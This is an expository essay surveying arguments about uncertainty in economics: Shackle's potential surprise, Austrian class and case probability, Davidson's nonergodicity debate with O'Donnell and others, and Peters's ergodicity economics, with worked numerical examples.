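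Katzner represents the residual by the empty set, which always has a probability of zero in a probability model. Leaving the residual at zero surprise, however, means that the directors can have no positive belief in any outcome on the list. The surprise at a hypothesis turning out false equals the lowest surprise assigned to any of its rivals, and the residual is a rival of everything on the list. If its surprise is zero, the directors would not be at all surprised to find any particular forecast wrong. They can still disbelieve some outcomes more than others.

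Risk analysts faced the same problem when they studied nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of the damage. They paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 report on American nuclear accidents. The critic says that the list of possible accidents is infinite while any analysis is finite, and he worries about the accidents left out. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point but deny that it is a reason not to build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too.

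Their solution was to add a category called "other" and ask what evidence there is about its probability. An analyst always has at least one piece of evidence, that no accident of this kind has happened yet. If one had, it would be on the list. Suppose reactors have run for a combined 1,000 years. If unlisted accidents happened on average once every 100 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. If they happened once every 10,000 reactor-years, it would be about 90%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate and hardly any against the lower one. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem to combine the record with her earlier opinion about the rate.

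Kaplan and Garrick were right that a catch-all probability can have some basis. But the record is a better guide to hazards that already existed unnoticed than to ones that people create later, such as a new way of attacking a reactor's computers. Kaplan and Garrick also offer no way to estimate the damage, which was the problem with the "anything else" line for the plant.

### Derbyshire's remedy

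Derbyshire thinks risk analysts still lack an adequate solution, and that potential surprise is at least part of one. Because surprises do not add up to a fixed total, an analyst can include the residual without deciding how much to set aside for it. She can also add new scenarios later without lowering the numbers for the others. Derbyshire worries that lowering a scenario's number could lead policymakers to neglect it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

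He adds that people tend to set aside too little probability for unlisted events. Someone estimating her chance of being late tomorrow may give a lower figure than the total she would get by considering oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend separately. This is a good reason to distrust a small catch-all probability. However, people who think too little about unlisted events could just as easily assign too much potential surprise to the residual.

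In another of his examples, a woman believes an urn holds only red and black balls, and is estimating the proportion of red ones when she draws a yellow ball. If she had given yellow a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem could never raise it, so she would have to start again with a new list of colours. To avoid this, the statistician Dennis Lindley advised never giving a probability of exactly zero to anything logically possible. She could have followed his advice by keeping a small probability for "some other colour". But she would still have to decide what yellow balls implied about blue and green ones, and potential surprise does not answer that question either.

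The evidence that surprise helps people plan is modest. In an experiment Derbyshire and colleagues published in 2025, participants imagined extreme values for the factors behind a scenario. They named less extreme values when asked for "extreme, yet still probable" ones than when asked for surprising ones. Derbyshire concedes that this was not a direct test of Shackle's theory. An analyst could also ask for surprising outcomes first and put probabilities on them afterwards.

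The closest practical version of Shackle's approach is scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s and 1980s. Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist, that there was an "essential unity" between this work and his own ideas. According to Derbyshire's earlier article, Shell's planners avoided probabilities because participants lost interest in unlikely futures that could have done great damage. One of their scenarios described an oil crisis, and Shell, unlike its rivals, cut its capacity before the crises of the 1970s. This single success is impressive, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many other scenarios Shell prepared for that never happened.

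Derbyshire also suggests that attention to the worst case might have prompted the British government to impose a strict quarantine sooner in early 2020. But focus outcomes do not always favour caution, because the output lost in a strict quarantine is also an arresting loss. Shackle's theory includes the unknown in the list of outcomes as the residual, but the residual cannot be a focus outcome because nobody can say how large a gain or loss it would bring, so it plays no part in the final choice.

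### Objections and replies

Shackle's rule leaves most outcomes out of the final comparison. Suppose two refurbishment plans have the same possible large saving and the same possible cost overrun, and each would be equally surprising under either plan. The plans differ only in their small saving, which would be $20 million under the first and $5 million under the second. The first plan is never worse and sometimes better, but the rule ranks the two equally because their focus outcomes are identical. Kwak adds that the rule saves the chooser little effort, since she must consider every outcome to find the most arresting ones.

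One reply is that Shackle was describing how people choose, and they do focus on best and worst cases. Earl (2024), in *G. L. S. Shackle’s introspective behavioral economics*, argues that Shackle anticipated parts of Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which people accept an option that is good enough, and of prospect theory, in which they judge gains and losses from a reference point. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as psychology, but it gives the directors no reason to ignore the difference between $20 million and $5 million.

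The numbers are also hard to elicit. Kaplan and Garrick explain a probability of 0.632 as a person's confidence that a blind draw from 1,000 numbered coupons will be 632 or lower. Potential surprise has no comparable standard, so two directors who both say 0.3 may not mean the same thing. Nobody can check their calibration either, because a surprise of 0.3 does not correspond to any frequency of events.

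Kwak replies that the choice can depend only on the order of the surprises, not their exact sizes. But this works only if, when the sizes change, we also adjust the formula for how arresting an outcome is. If the directors square every surprise in the table, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.2 becomes 0.04, but the order stays the same. With the formula unchanged, the bold director now scores the launch at 31.2 and the refurbishment at about 27.2, so she switches to the launch even though nobody has changed their mind about which outcomes are more surprising.

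Another difficulty is that many outcomes can be perfectly possible at once, and potential surprise does not rank them because it is zero for each. On the morning of the launch, nothing in particular prevents a delivery van from arriving safely or from breaking down. If the directors know that vans break down on one day in a hundred, two zeros cannot express that knowledge. They could say that a breakdown would surprise them a little, but then their surprise would depend on the frequency. Katzner introduced a second measure, potential confirmation, for how confident a person would feel about a hypothesis. Kwak notes that it need not equal one minus the surprise, so it could separate two outcomes that both have zero surprise, though the directors would then have to supply two numbers for each outcome instead of one.

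A probability model can also reserve a share for the unknown. Suppose the colleague had set aside 0.1 for "anything else" and given high, moderate and low sales 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27. When somebody mentioned the patent claim, he could have given it 0.06 from the reserve and left the other three probabilities unchanged. Shackle thought it an "insidious fallacy" to believe that such a reserve solves the problem, because nobody knows how large it should be. If it is too small, new outcomes will use it up and the earlier probabilities will have to fall.

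The directors still have to decide how much cash to keep for events they have not imagined, and giving those events a surprise of zero does not help them choose the amount. A firm can learn something about the right amount, though, by checking how often unlisted events decided whether its past projects succeeded or failed. Some mainstream economists have also taken up Shackle's problem. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers decision trees that grow over time in ways that nobody can model in full detail.

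## Austrian economists on single cases and economic prediction

Shackle replaced probability with another measure, but many economists of the Austrian school, which began in Vienna in the 1870s, thought that no measure could apply to decisions like building the plant. In the main argument for this view, Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) held that a numerical probability describes how a class of events behaves, and that people's choices on a particular occasion belong to no such class.

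### Class and case probability

In *Human Action*, first published in 1949, Mises (1996) distinguished two kinds of incomplete knowledge. With class probability, we know (or assume we know) everything about how a whole class behaves, but nothing about any one member except that it belongs to the class. With case probability, we know some of the factors that will determine a particular event but not others.

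Mises's first example is a lottery with ninety tickets, of which the organisers will draw five. We know everything about the tickets as a group but nothing that distinguishes ticket 37 from the rest. Mises added that the calculus of probability only repeats this knowledge in algebra, but he exaggerated when he called it "quite useless for the gambler". If a ticket costs $1 and each winning ticket pays $20, the average ticket returns $1.11. If each pays $15, it returns 83 cents. A gambler who does this sum can tell a good lottery from a bad one, even though she doesn't know whether ticket 37 will win.

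Mises argued that we reason differently about a football match. Suppose the Blues have always beaten the Yellows. If we treated the matches as a class, he said, we would be certain that the Blues will win tomorrow. Nobody is certain, so we must be treating the record as one favourable sign among other things we know. But eight wins in eight matches do not require us to estimate the frequency of wins at 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary defeat to the record, gives 90%.

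Mises took his main example from the American presidential election of 1944. Someone who offered to bet three dollars to one on Roosevelt was showing both an opinion and a liking for bets. Someone who expected him to get 25 million votes out of 45 million was estimating the result, not a probability. Mises thought there was only one election of this type, so "Roosevelt's chances are 9 to 1" could not mean that he would win nine out of ten of them. He concluded that the number was a metaphor comparing Roosevelt to a man who holds 90% of the tickets in a lottery. He thought even that man's 90% gives us no substantial information about the coming draw.

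Yet the man would be foolish to swap his tickets for the other 10%. The odds could also have a literal meaning, since Mises mentioned that the vote estimate might come from a Gallup poll. If polls showing a lead of this size had picked the wrong winner one time in ten, "9 to 1" would describe a class of polls, even though the election was unique. Researchers have since kept similar records for forecasts based on judgement.

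### The two von Mises brothers

Ludwig's younger brother Richard, a mathematician, was the main founder of the frequency theory of probability. He allowed probabilities only within a "collective", a long sequence of observations that meets two conditions. The proportion with a given attribute must approach a fixed limit, and no rule for picking out part of the sequence may change that limit. Throws of a die qualify, because counting only every third throw still gives a six one time in six. His counterexample was a road with a small stone every tenth of a mile and a large one at each full mile. One stone in ten is large, but the proportion rises to one in five if a walker starts at a large stone and counts only every second one. Because a single case is not a collective, he called the probability that a particular man will die next year "utter nonsense".

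Hoppe (2007), in *The Limits of Numerical Probability*, reads Ludwig as having refined this theory. If we know nothing about a ticket except that it belongs to the lottery, we have no rule for picking out the winners, so Ludwig did not need randomness as a separate condition. By contrast, van den Hauwe (2011), in *John Maynard Keynes and Ludwig von Mises on Probability*, places Ludwig closer to Keynes. Richard considered probabilities facts about the world, whereas Ludwig thought that even class probability expressed incomplete knowledge. Ludwig also believed that if A leads to B in only 70% of cases, physicists have failed to separate two different causes within A. Richard thought it a prejudice to expect a deterministic explanation behind every statistical law. Richard recognised only one scientific concept of probability, while Ludwig accepted a second, non-numerical one.

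Van den Hauwe has the better case on this point, since Ludwig von Mises defined class probability by what we know. The point makes little difference to economics, because both Ludwig and his brother Richard doubted that human affairs supply proper collectives.

Ludwig von Mises never fully explained why class probability doesn't apply to human actions, and Hoppe tries to fill the gap. He argues first that we can talk to people and learn their reasons, which we can't do with bottles that might break, so we always know something that separates one person's action from another's. He also argues that people learn and may do things nobody has done before, so no run of observations is long enough to reveal every possible action. The second argument is better, because an action that nobody has invented yet has no past frequency. Against the first, knowing more about an individual may only be a reason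 to use a narrower class, as when an inspector separates thick bottles from thin ones.

### One driver in five classes

Mises thought insurers stay safely within class probability. Suppose ten men each put their name in a box, and the man whose name is drawn must pay $100. An insurer who covers all ten for $10 each collects $100 and pays out $100, but one who covers only one of them for $10 is gambling.

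A real insurer must first decide which people to group together. Suppose Anna, who is 23 and lives in a rural district, applies for motor insurance. The company has last year's records, in which the average claim is $8,000. Each premium in the table would just cover the claims of its class.

| Class | Drivers | Claims | Frequency | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | $400 |
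| Drivers under 25 | 8,000 | 960 | 12% | $960 |
| Drivers in her district | 6,000 | 180 | 3% | $240 |
| Under 25 in her district | 400 | 32 | 8% | $640 |
| Under 25 in her district with her car model | 10 | 1 | 10% | $800 |

Anna belongs to all five classes, and every frequency is correct. The broadest class leaves out things the company knows about her. The narrowest uses the most information, but one more claim would have doubled the premium based on it, and one fewer would have cut that premium to zero. Actuaries have formulas for blending the record of a small class with that of a larger one, but somebody has to choose the larger class. The company must also judge whether people will drive next year as they did last year.

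Class probability needs judgement too, and Mises partly admitted this. He wrote that an insurer must cover a whole class "or what can reasonably be considered as such". He also described a doctor who knows that 70% of patients recover from a disease and so gives a stranger's chances as 7 to 3. If the doctor treats the man and finds him young and vigorous, he may raise the odds to 9 to 1. Mises insisted that the doctor was still talking about a class, that of young, vigorous patients, even if the figures came only from his memory of earlier cases. But the doctor chose that class by looking at factors behind this one man's illness. A banker who remembers a hundred loans to factory owners could choose a class for a new borrower in the same way. Her cases are fewer and less alike, and business conditions change faster than diseases do, but these are differences of degree.

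Frequencies can also be useful for events that people cause, so the distinction between nature and human action does not determine where probability applies. Motor insurers use frequencies successfully even though drivers cause accidents by speeding, drinking or looking at their phones. In a passage that van den Hauwe quotes, Mises objected that the numbers of crimes and suicides change from year to year, usually by a little. But death rates change too, and he was willing to use mortality tables by assuming that those rates would stay the same.

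### Entrepreneurs, patterns and expectations

Mises used the distinction to explain profit. A fruit dealer who knows that one apple in fifty will rot treats the loss as an ordinary cost. His competitors do the same, so none of them profits from knowing it. The directors of the $100 million plant, however, can profit only if they judge future demand better than others do, or are lucky. If everyone correctly foresaw strong demand, rivals would bid up the price of land and machines until the gain disappeared. Past prices help, but they record conditions that may not last. Mises Wire's *The Problem with “Predictive” Theories of Economics* states the Austrian view that the entrepreneur's appraisal of the future can never be reduced to a calculation.

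This explains well why competition does not eliminate profit, but it doesn't show that assigning probabilities is impossible. If one firm put the probability of strong demand at 0.2 and another put it at 0.6, they would also offer different prices for the same land.

Mises concluded that economists can use theory to predict the direction of a change but not its size. He thought they could be certain that a fall in demand lowers the price, other things being equal. They could not calculate by how much, because he saw no constant relations between economic quantities.

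Friedrich Hayek was less hostile to mathematics than Mises, with whom he had worked in Vienna. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he argued that economists can often predict a pattern without predicting magnitudes. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can tell what kinds of moves to expect, but to predict the score she would need to know the condition of every player at every moment. *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations* (Caplan 1999) quotes Hayek's praise for algebra as a way to describe the general character of a pattern when nobody knows the numbers.

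A simple market shows what he meant. Suppose buyers demand a − bP units at price P and sellers supply c + dP, with b and d positive. Demand equals supply when P = (a − c)/(b + d). If a falls by 10 and nothing else changes, the price must fall, whatever the values of b and d. But it falls by 5 if b + d is 2, and by only 1 if b + d is 10. An economist could estimate b and d from past sales, but would then have to assume that buyers and sellers will keep responding the same way. If c also falls, by 12, the price rises. When several things change at once, even the direction depends on the sizes of the changes, so pattern predictions are safest where one influence dominates.

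Ludwig Lachmann (1906–1990), a student of Hayek's whom Shackle strongly influenced, doubted that economists could predict even that much. He argued that expectations do not follow from events in any regular way. When the price of copper jumps, one manufacturer expects a boom and buys, while another thinks the price has peaked and sells. What they expect next year will depend on things they haven't yet learned, which nobody can know in advance. Lachmann called the future unknowable, though not unimaginable. In the example above, a falling price might convince buyers that it will fall further, so they wait, and a drops again. An economist can explain this afterwards by asking the buyers what they were thinking.

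Other Austrians thought Lachmann went too far. Hoppe called the claim that the future is unknowable to everyone self-contradictory and "devoid of common sense". Lachmann presumably expected shops to open in the morning and accept his money. But a copper company could not use regularities of that kind to decide what to invest.

### How far markets correct errors

The same disagreement divides Austrians over whether markets correct mistakes. Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, was the most confident that they do. Suppose a tool sells for $20 in one town and $30 in another because nobody has noticed the difference. An alert trader buys in the first town and sells in the second, and others copy her until the gap nearly closes. Kirzner saw profit as the reward for discovering such errors, and thought the search for it brings people's plans into line. Hayek also saw a tendency for plans to come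 into agreement, but in 1937 he wrote that whether this tendency exists is a question of fact that logic could not settle.

Lachmann accepted that traders remove errors but denied that this must bring a market closer to balance, because people keep making new errors and firms that act on opposite expectations cannot all be right. His doubts are most convincing for long investments. A trader comparing two prices can see both today, but nobody can buy a plant's output in year fifteen and sell it now, so an error about that year may last until the money is gone. Which view fits a given market depends on whether people find errors faster than they make them, and neither economist measured this.

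### Caplan's objection and the replies

Bryan Caplan, an American economist who once considered himself an Austrian, attacked the idea of case probability. He argued that every event is unique, even a throw of dice, which happens at a particular time in a casino with its own degree of honesty. If uniqueness rules out numerical probabilities, we can never use them. In *Probability, Common Sense, and Realism*, Caplan (2001) reports the Austrian Walter Block's answer that class probability still applies if a roulette wheel is only slightly dishonest. Caplan replied that "slight" is itself a quantitative judgement about a unique wheel. He was right, and Block's answer makes the line between class and case probability one of degree.

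Another Austrian, Guido Hülsmann, based his defence on human choice instead of uniqueness. In *Why Austrian Economics Is More Reality-Based than the Neoclassical Approach* (Mises Wire, 1999), he argued that no laws govern what people choose, and pointed to innovators, who keep changing how others behave. Caplan answered that we can give big innovations a low probability, and that their effects are often easy to foresee. Once cars appeared, for example, people could readily predict petrol stations. Caplan's reply works better for the consequences of an invention than for the invention itself.

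Caplan's positive argument was that people's choices reveal their degrees of belief, just as their purchases reveal what they would pay. A woman may say she has no idea how likely she is to be murdered in her neighbourhood, but she would move if she thought the chance was 90% a year and stop taking precautions if she thought it was zero.

Her behaviour rules out extreme probabilities but doesn't determine a single one. Suppose she would pay at most $2,400 a year in extra rent to live somewhere safer. If she values avoiding death at $8 million, she must think that moving cuts her annual risk by 0.03 percentage points. If she values it at $2 million, the figure is 0.12 percentage points. Bets for small sums of money avoid this problem, but Mises had already objected that betting odds also reflect how much a person likes to bet. Kay and King add that most people sensibly decline bets on things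 they do not understand. Refusals can still reveal a range, though. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if demand is weak. Someone who would buy it for 20 cents, sell it for 50 and do neither at prices in between has put the probability of weak demand between 20% and 50%.

Caplan also claimed that nobody can act, or even argue against probability, without beliefs about probabilities. His example is sending a paper to the *American Economic Review*, but to do this he only needs to believe that it is better than sending the paper anywhere else. That belief is a ranking, which Keynes and Mises could both accept.

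The two sides also disagreed about opportunities that people overlook completely. Caplan treated overlooking an outcome as giving it a probability of zero, and objected that someone who really did this and then saw the outcome happen would have to conclude that she was deluded. Callahan (2008) replied in *Caplan Notes Flaw in Bayesian Updating Theory* that this objection relies on the Bayesian rule for revising beliefs, and his title calls the difficulty a flaw in that rule. The Austrians have the better of this exchange, because overlooking an outcome is different from believing it impossible. If somebody asks a trader whether a tool might sell for more in the next town, she may answer "quite possibly" and go to look. If she had believed it impossible, the question alone would have given her no reason to go.

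## The mathematical argument from nonergodic processes

Austrian economists doubted numerical forecasts because people make choices that nobody can foresee. The post-Keynesian Paul Davidson (1930–2024) based his objection on the mathematics of random processes instead. He argued that past data yield reliable probabilities only if the economy is ergodic, which means roughly that one long history has the same averages as all possible histories taken together. Davidson thought this condition fails for the most important decisions, so investors could have perfect records of the past and still not know the probabilities.

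### Stationary and ergodic processes

A random process generates a series of outcomes partly by chance, such as a firm's monthly sales. It is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date. If Xₜ is the outcome in month t, then for any number of months k, any delay h and any values a₁ to aₖ:

P(X₁ ≤ a₁, …, Xₖ ≤ aₖ) = P(X₁₊ₕ ≤ a₁, …, Xₖ₊ₕ ≤ aₖ)

The chance of three bad months in a row, for instance, is the same this spring as in thirty years' time.

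Ergodicity concerns averages. Kirstein (2015), in *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics*, distinguishes the time average, which comes from following one history, from the ensemble average, which covers every possible state of the system. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann assumed that the two were equal, and called this a trick to simplify the mathematics. A stationary process is ergodic if, with probability one,

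(1/n) · [f(X₁) + … + f(Xₙ)] → E[f(X₁)] as n grows,

for every quantity f that has a finite average. The left side is the average over one history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. If f is 1 in a bad month and 0 in any other, the share of bad months in one long history approaches the probability of a bad month.

Suppose a woman has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. She picks one at random and tosses it forever. The process is stationary because, before she picks, the chance of heads is 50% on every toss. But the share of heads she sees tends to 90% if she picked the first coin and to 10% if she picked the second, so the process is not ergodic. The 50% is an average across many people who each pick a coin, and it is a poor long-run forecast for any one of them. Even in ten tosses, the chance that one person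 gets exactly five heads is only about 1 in 670.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson argued that economists can treat past observations as a sample of the future, as statistical forecasting requires, only if the process is ergodic. But he held that the most important decisions are what Shackle called crucial, meaning that they change the circumstances in which people make them. He concluded that the economy is not ergodic in these cases and that no amount of past data gives reliable probabilities for them.

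Davidson used the argument in 1982–83 against rational expectations, the theory that people's forecasts match the probabilities the economy generates. In *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* (1991) he also rejected subjective probabilities as a general account of how people decide. He saw nonergodicity as a modern way to express Keynes's 1937 remark that "we simply do not know".

Nonergodicity also gave Davidson a basis for Keynes's account of why people hold cash, and he thought it explained why they sign contracts that fix their later payments and receipts. In *Can future systemic financial risks be quantified?* (2009), he added that in an ergodic world lenders and borrowers could calculate what everyone would be able to repay, so a wave of defaults could not happen. In a nonergodic world, he argued, one can happen, but nobody can predict it. His explanation of cash is sensible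 but doesn't depend on nonergodicity, because a firm facing known risks also needs a reserve if it cannot borrow quickly after a bad outcome.

Davidson traced the opposing view to a remark by the American economist Paul Samuelson. In *What Classical and Neoclassical Monetary Theory Really Was*, Samuelson (1968) recalled believing, between the ages of 17 and 22, that an economy settles into the same long-run equilibrium wherever it starts. He named this the "ergodic hypothesis" by analogy with physics. In his example, men and women each spend three-quarters of their money on their own sex's products and a quarter on the other's. Both groups have $100 until somebody gives the women another $100. After one round of spending the women have $175 and the men $125, then $162.50 and $137.50, and eventually $150 each, just as they would if the men had received the extra $100. Samuelson wrote that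 he and his fellow theorists hoped to leave out lasting effects of the past, which would take the subject "out of the realm of science into the realm of genuine history".

In *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, on the website of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), Davidson misread this to mean that economists must impose the ergodic hypothesis to be scientific. Samuelson was describing a simplification, and he jokingly called his younger self a jackass. He also noted that in more realistic moods economists used models in which history does matter, since "Spain would never be the same after Columbus". O'Donnell makes a similar complaint and credits Dirk Ehnts and Miguel Carrión Álvarez with noticing the problem first.

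Davidson's other main example was astronomy. He thought that astronomers can predict eclipses to within seconds because the heavens follow an ergodic process, and that human action could not change the future in an ergodic world. But ergodicity does not make events predictable or fix them in advance. Repeated tosses of a single fair coin are ergodic, and nobody can predict the next one. Eclipses are predictable because planets and moons move very regularly. A planet stays close to its own orbit instead of passing through every orbit its energy would allow, so the solar system is more like the coin that the woman picked once and kept.

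### The dispute of 2014 to 2016

Rod O'Donnell attacked the whole approach in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty* (2014). He argued that uncertainty comes from people's limited abilities and knowledge, not from the process that generates events. He also argued that Keynes had rejected the assumption of perfect knowledge and did not need to reject ergodicity.

O'Donnell's most important objection was that nobody could ever find out whether the economy is ergodic. Ergodicity is defined by what happens to an average as a history becomes infinitely long, but every actual record is finite. If the plant's directors have forty years of sales figures, either an ergodic or a nonergodic process could have produced them. Davidson's theory therefore bases people's uncertainty on a fact they cannot check.

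Davidson (2015), in *A rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique of the ergodic/nonergodic explanation of Keynes's concept*, replied that Keynes's theory requires only some decisions to be nonergodic, not all economic activity. He also argued that O'Donnell's scepticism would support laissez-faire, because officials who cannot understand the economy may only make things worse by intervening. This is a weak objection, since investors have the same limits as officials. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, quotes a better objection from the rejoinder, that if nobody can know anything about a process before the end of time, astronomers should not be able to predict eclipses.

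O'Donnell answered that he had been writing only about economics. But Davidson had a point, because finite evidence can support a model without proving it. No finite run of tosses proves that a coin is fair, yet people reasonably accept that some coins are. Davidson therefore needed to provide such evidence for his own claim. In *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016), as Olesen reports, O'Donnell demanded that Davidson's supporters show that the economy is nonergodic "and not merely assume this". Davidson offered the financial crisis of 2007–2009 as sufficient evidence against the mainstream axioms. The crisis is good evidence that many models were wrong, but an ergodic process can also produce a rare disaster.

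Others thought the two men were partly arguing about different things. Rosser (2015), in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*, judged that both had made valid points. According to Olesen, Rosser based Keynesian uncertainty on both the process and people's limited knowledge of it. In *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, Álvarez and Ehnts (2016) compared "ergodicity" to a shibboleth, a word that marks membership of a party and means little to anyone else. They argued that only a mathematical model, not an economy, can be ergodic or nonergodic.

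Rosser's main contribution was to separate ergodicity from stationarity. Keynes had complained that economic data lack homogeneity over time, and Davidson had written in the INET article that this lack is sufficient for nonergodicity. Rosser pointed out that a nonstationary series may be ergodic. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time on odd days and 40% on even days. Its probabilities depend on the date, so it is not stationary, but the share of heads tends to 50% in every history. Rosser added that some series become stationary after a simple transformation. If a firm's sales rise by about three units a month, average sales are not constant over time, but the average monthly change may be.

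In *On an Example of Vienneau's*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) had already made the same criticism of other post-Keynesians. He wrote that nonstationarity is neither sufficient nor necessary for nonergodicity. He also wrote that an ergodic process can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until detailed forecasts fail.

### The coins as a test

Davidson wrote in the INET article that if a system is nonergodic, past data provide no statistically reliable estimates of future probabilities. The coin that the woman picked once and kept is a counterexample. Its process is nonergodic, yet a probability model describes it completely. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. If the first three tosses are heads, Bayes' theorem gives a 99.9% probability that she picked the 90% coin, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to almost 0.9. The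 past tosses then provide a reliable estimate of the probabilities of future ones.

The result is much more general than the example. Shalizi explains a theorem that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. One of them is drawn at random at the start and generates the whole history, so someone who sees only that history sees what looks like an ergodic process. The blog post *Classifying Decision-making Environments* (2013) uses a looser definition, by which a process is ergodic if past averages cannot persistently differ from future ones. The coin would count as ergodic by that definition, but not by the mathematical one. O'Donnell also accused Davidson's school of using two conflicting definitions.

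An ergodic process, on the other hand, can be of little help to a forecaster. Suppose the woman now tosses her coin once a year, and before each new toss there is a 1% chance that she swaps it for the other one. She will use both coins equally often in the long run, so every history tends to 50% heads and the process is ergodic. But after 1,000 years the share of heads will still differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points on average. A forty-year record has a 68% chance of containing no swap.

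| Process | Stationary? | Ergodic? | What a forecaster can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, picked at random and kept | Yes | No | A few tosses identify the coin for good |
| 60% heads on odd days, 40% on even days | No | Yes | A long record reveals the pattern |
| Two coins, with a 1% chance of a swap each year | Yes | Yes | The record identifies the current coin, but not when she will swap it |

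If the forecaster knows the 1% figure and is sure that the 90% coin is in use today, she can still calculate the probability of heads in twenty years. Allowing for possible swaps, it is 0.77. Now suppose she has forty years of tosses without a swap and doesn't know how likely swaps are. She would see such a record 96% of the time if the annual chance of a swap were 0.1%, and still 14% of the time if it were 5%. The probability of heads in twenty years is 0.88 under the first figure and 0.55 under the second. She cannot tell from the record which figure to use, even though both processes are ergodic.

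This supports O'Donnell more than Davidson, because her problem is not knowing how the process changes. A Bayesian could assign probabilities to the possible swap rates and average the forecasts. But with so little evidence about swaps, the answer would depend heavily on the probabilities she started with. She at least knows both coins, but the plant's directors would also have to worry about somebody introducing a coin nobody has seen.

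Part of Davidson's case still holds. Averages across many cases can mislead someone who faces only one. If each town has its own permanent level of demand, a national average is a poor forecast for a plant that serves a single town, and its directors should use that town's record instead. We also learn little about the alternatives from a single history. Suppose two technical standards compete, and buyers prefer whichever is already more popular. Once one dominates, its sales may be easy to forecast, but the record doesn't show what would have happened under the other. Shalizi accepts that extrapolating to such alternatives takes strong assumptions. This matters for governments, which often want to know what would happen if they changed the system.

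Olesen suggests that Davidson could have avoided the quarrel by calling the economy "non-repetitive". The word fits Davidson's economics better, but he could then no longer rely on the mathematical proof. Whether an economy repeats itself closely enough for forecasting is a question of fact, and the answer may be different for electricity demand next winter and the price of copper in twenty years. Forecasts that fail after structural breaks are better evidence on that question than the definition of ergodicity.

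Nonergodicity also doesn't prevent people from holding subjective probabilities. In *Paul Davidson (1930-2024) and the founding of Post Keynesian economics*, Galbraith, Palley and Vernengo (2024) admire Davidson but call his rejection of probability theory "absolutist". They point out that people may use probabilities to organise their thoughts even if no probabilities govern the world. Those beliefs affect what people buy and build, so economists have a reason to study them.

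### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, also thinks that economists have neglected ergodicity, but his complaint differs from Davidson's. He assumes that a gamble's outcomes and probabilities are known, and asks which average the gambler should care about.

In Peters's best-known example, discussed in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), a player tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Heads raises her wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. If she starts with $100, she will have either $150 or $60 after one round, an average of $105, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, leave her with $90. Over a long series she gets about as many heads as tails, so her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95).

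After 100 rounds the expected value is about $13,150, but a player with fifty heads has 52 cents. About 14% of players finish with more than they started with. More than half of the expected value comes from histories with at least 71 heads, which have a probability of about 1 in 60,000. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, remarked that an ensemble average assumes an infinite number of parallel universes. Peters thinks a player should maximise the rate at which her own wealth grows over time, because she cannot collect the winnings of her luckier copies.

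Decision theorists reply that expected utility already allows for this. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. The expected change in utility from Peters's gamble is then ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053, so the player should refuse it. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) states more generally that a person who maximises growth behaves like one who maximises expected utility, with a utility function that fits how the gambles change wealth.

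The economist Alexis Akira Toda is harsher in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023). He interprets Peters as recommending Kelly's criterion, a rule gamblers have known since 1956 for choosing how much of their wealth to stake. In Peters's gamble the best share is a quarter. Heads then raises the player's wealth by 12.5% and tails lowers it by 10%, so it grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run. It would shrink if she staked everything. Peters credits Kelly and describes his own contribution as framing the matter as a question of ergodicity.

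Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, accept that the two theories can lead to the same decisions, but object that expected utility theory can also lead to wrong ones. In their example, the expected utility of a repeated gamble grows by 5% a round, while any individual gambler's utility falls by about 5% a round in the long run. A gambler who followed expected utility theory would therefore keep playing as her utility fell.

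This shows that maximising expected utility can lead to almost certain long-run losses, but not that it is irrational for someone who has that utility function. She might care enough about a tiny chance of enormous wealth to accept them. Most people do not, which is a good reason to doubt that they have such a utility function. The player may also stop before losses become almost certain. After ten rounds of the original gamble, 38% of players are still ahead. Peters's rule is good advice for someone who reinvests everything many times and wants her wealth to grow, but that aim is a preference, which can't be derived from mathematics.

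The theories differ most clearly in what they predict when the gambles change. If each toss adds or removes a fixed number of dollars, a person who wants the fastest growth should choose the gamble with the highest average gain, as long as she can't go bankrupt. If each toss multiplies her wealth, she should act as if she had Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. In the usual version of expected utility theory, she has the same utility function in both cases.

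Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this in an early experiment and reported results that favoured the growth theory. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran an experiment with real consequences for participants. They exposed people to different wealth dynamics, estimated a separate utility function for each, and preregistered their analyses. They concluded that the growth theory predicts people's choices. Preregistration makes the finding more credible, but Peters is a co-author, so an independent replication would be useful. People might also change their choices because they learn which ones earn more in each game, without comparing time averages.

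## The formal case for assigning probabilities and the replies of mainstream economists

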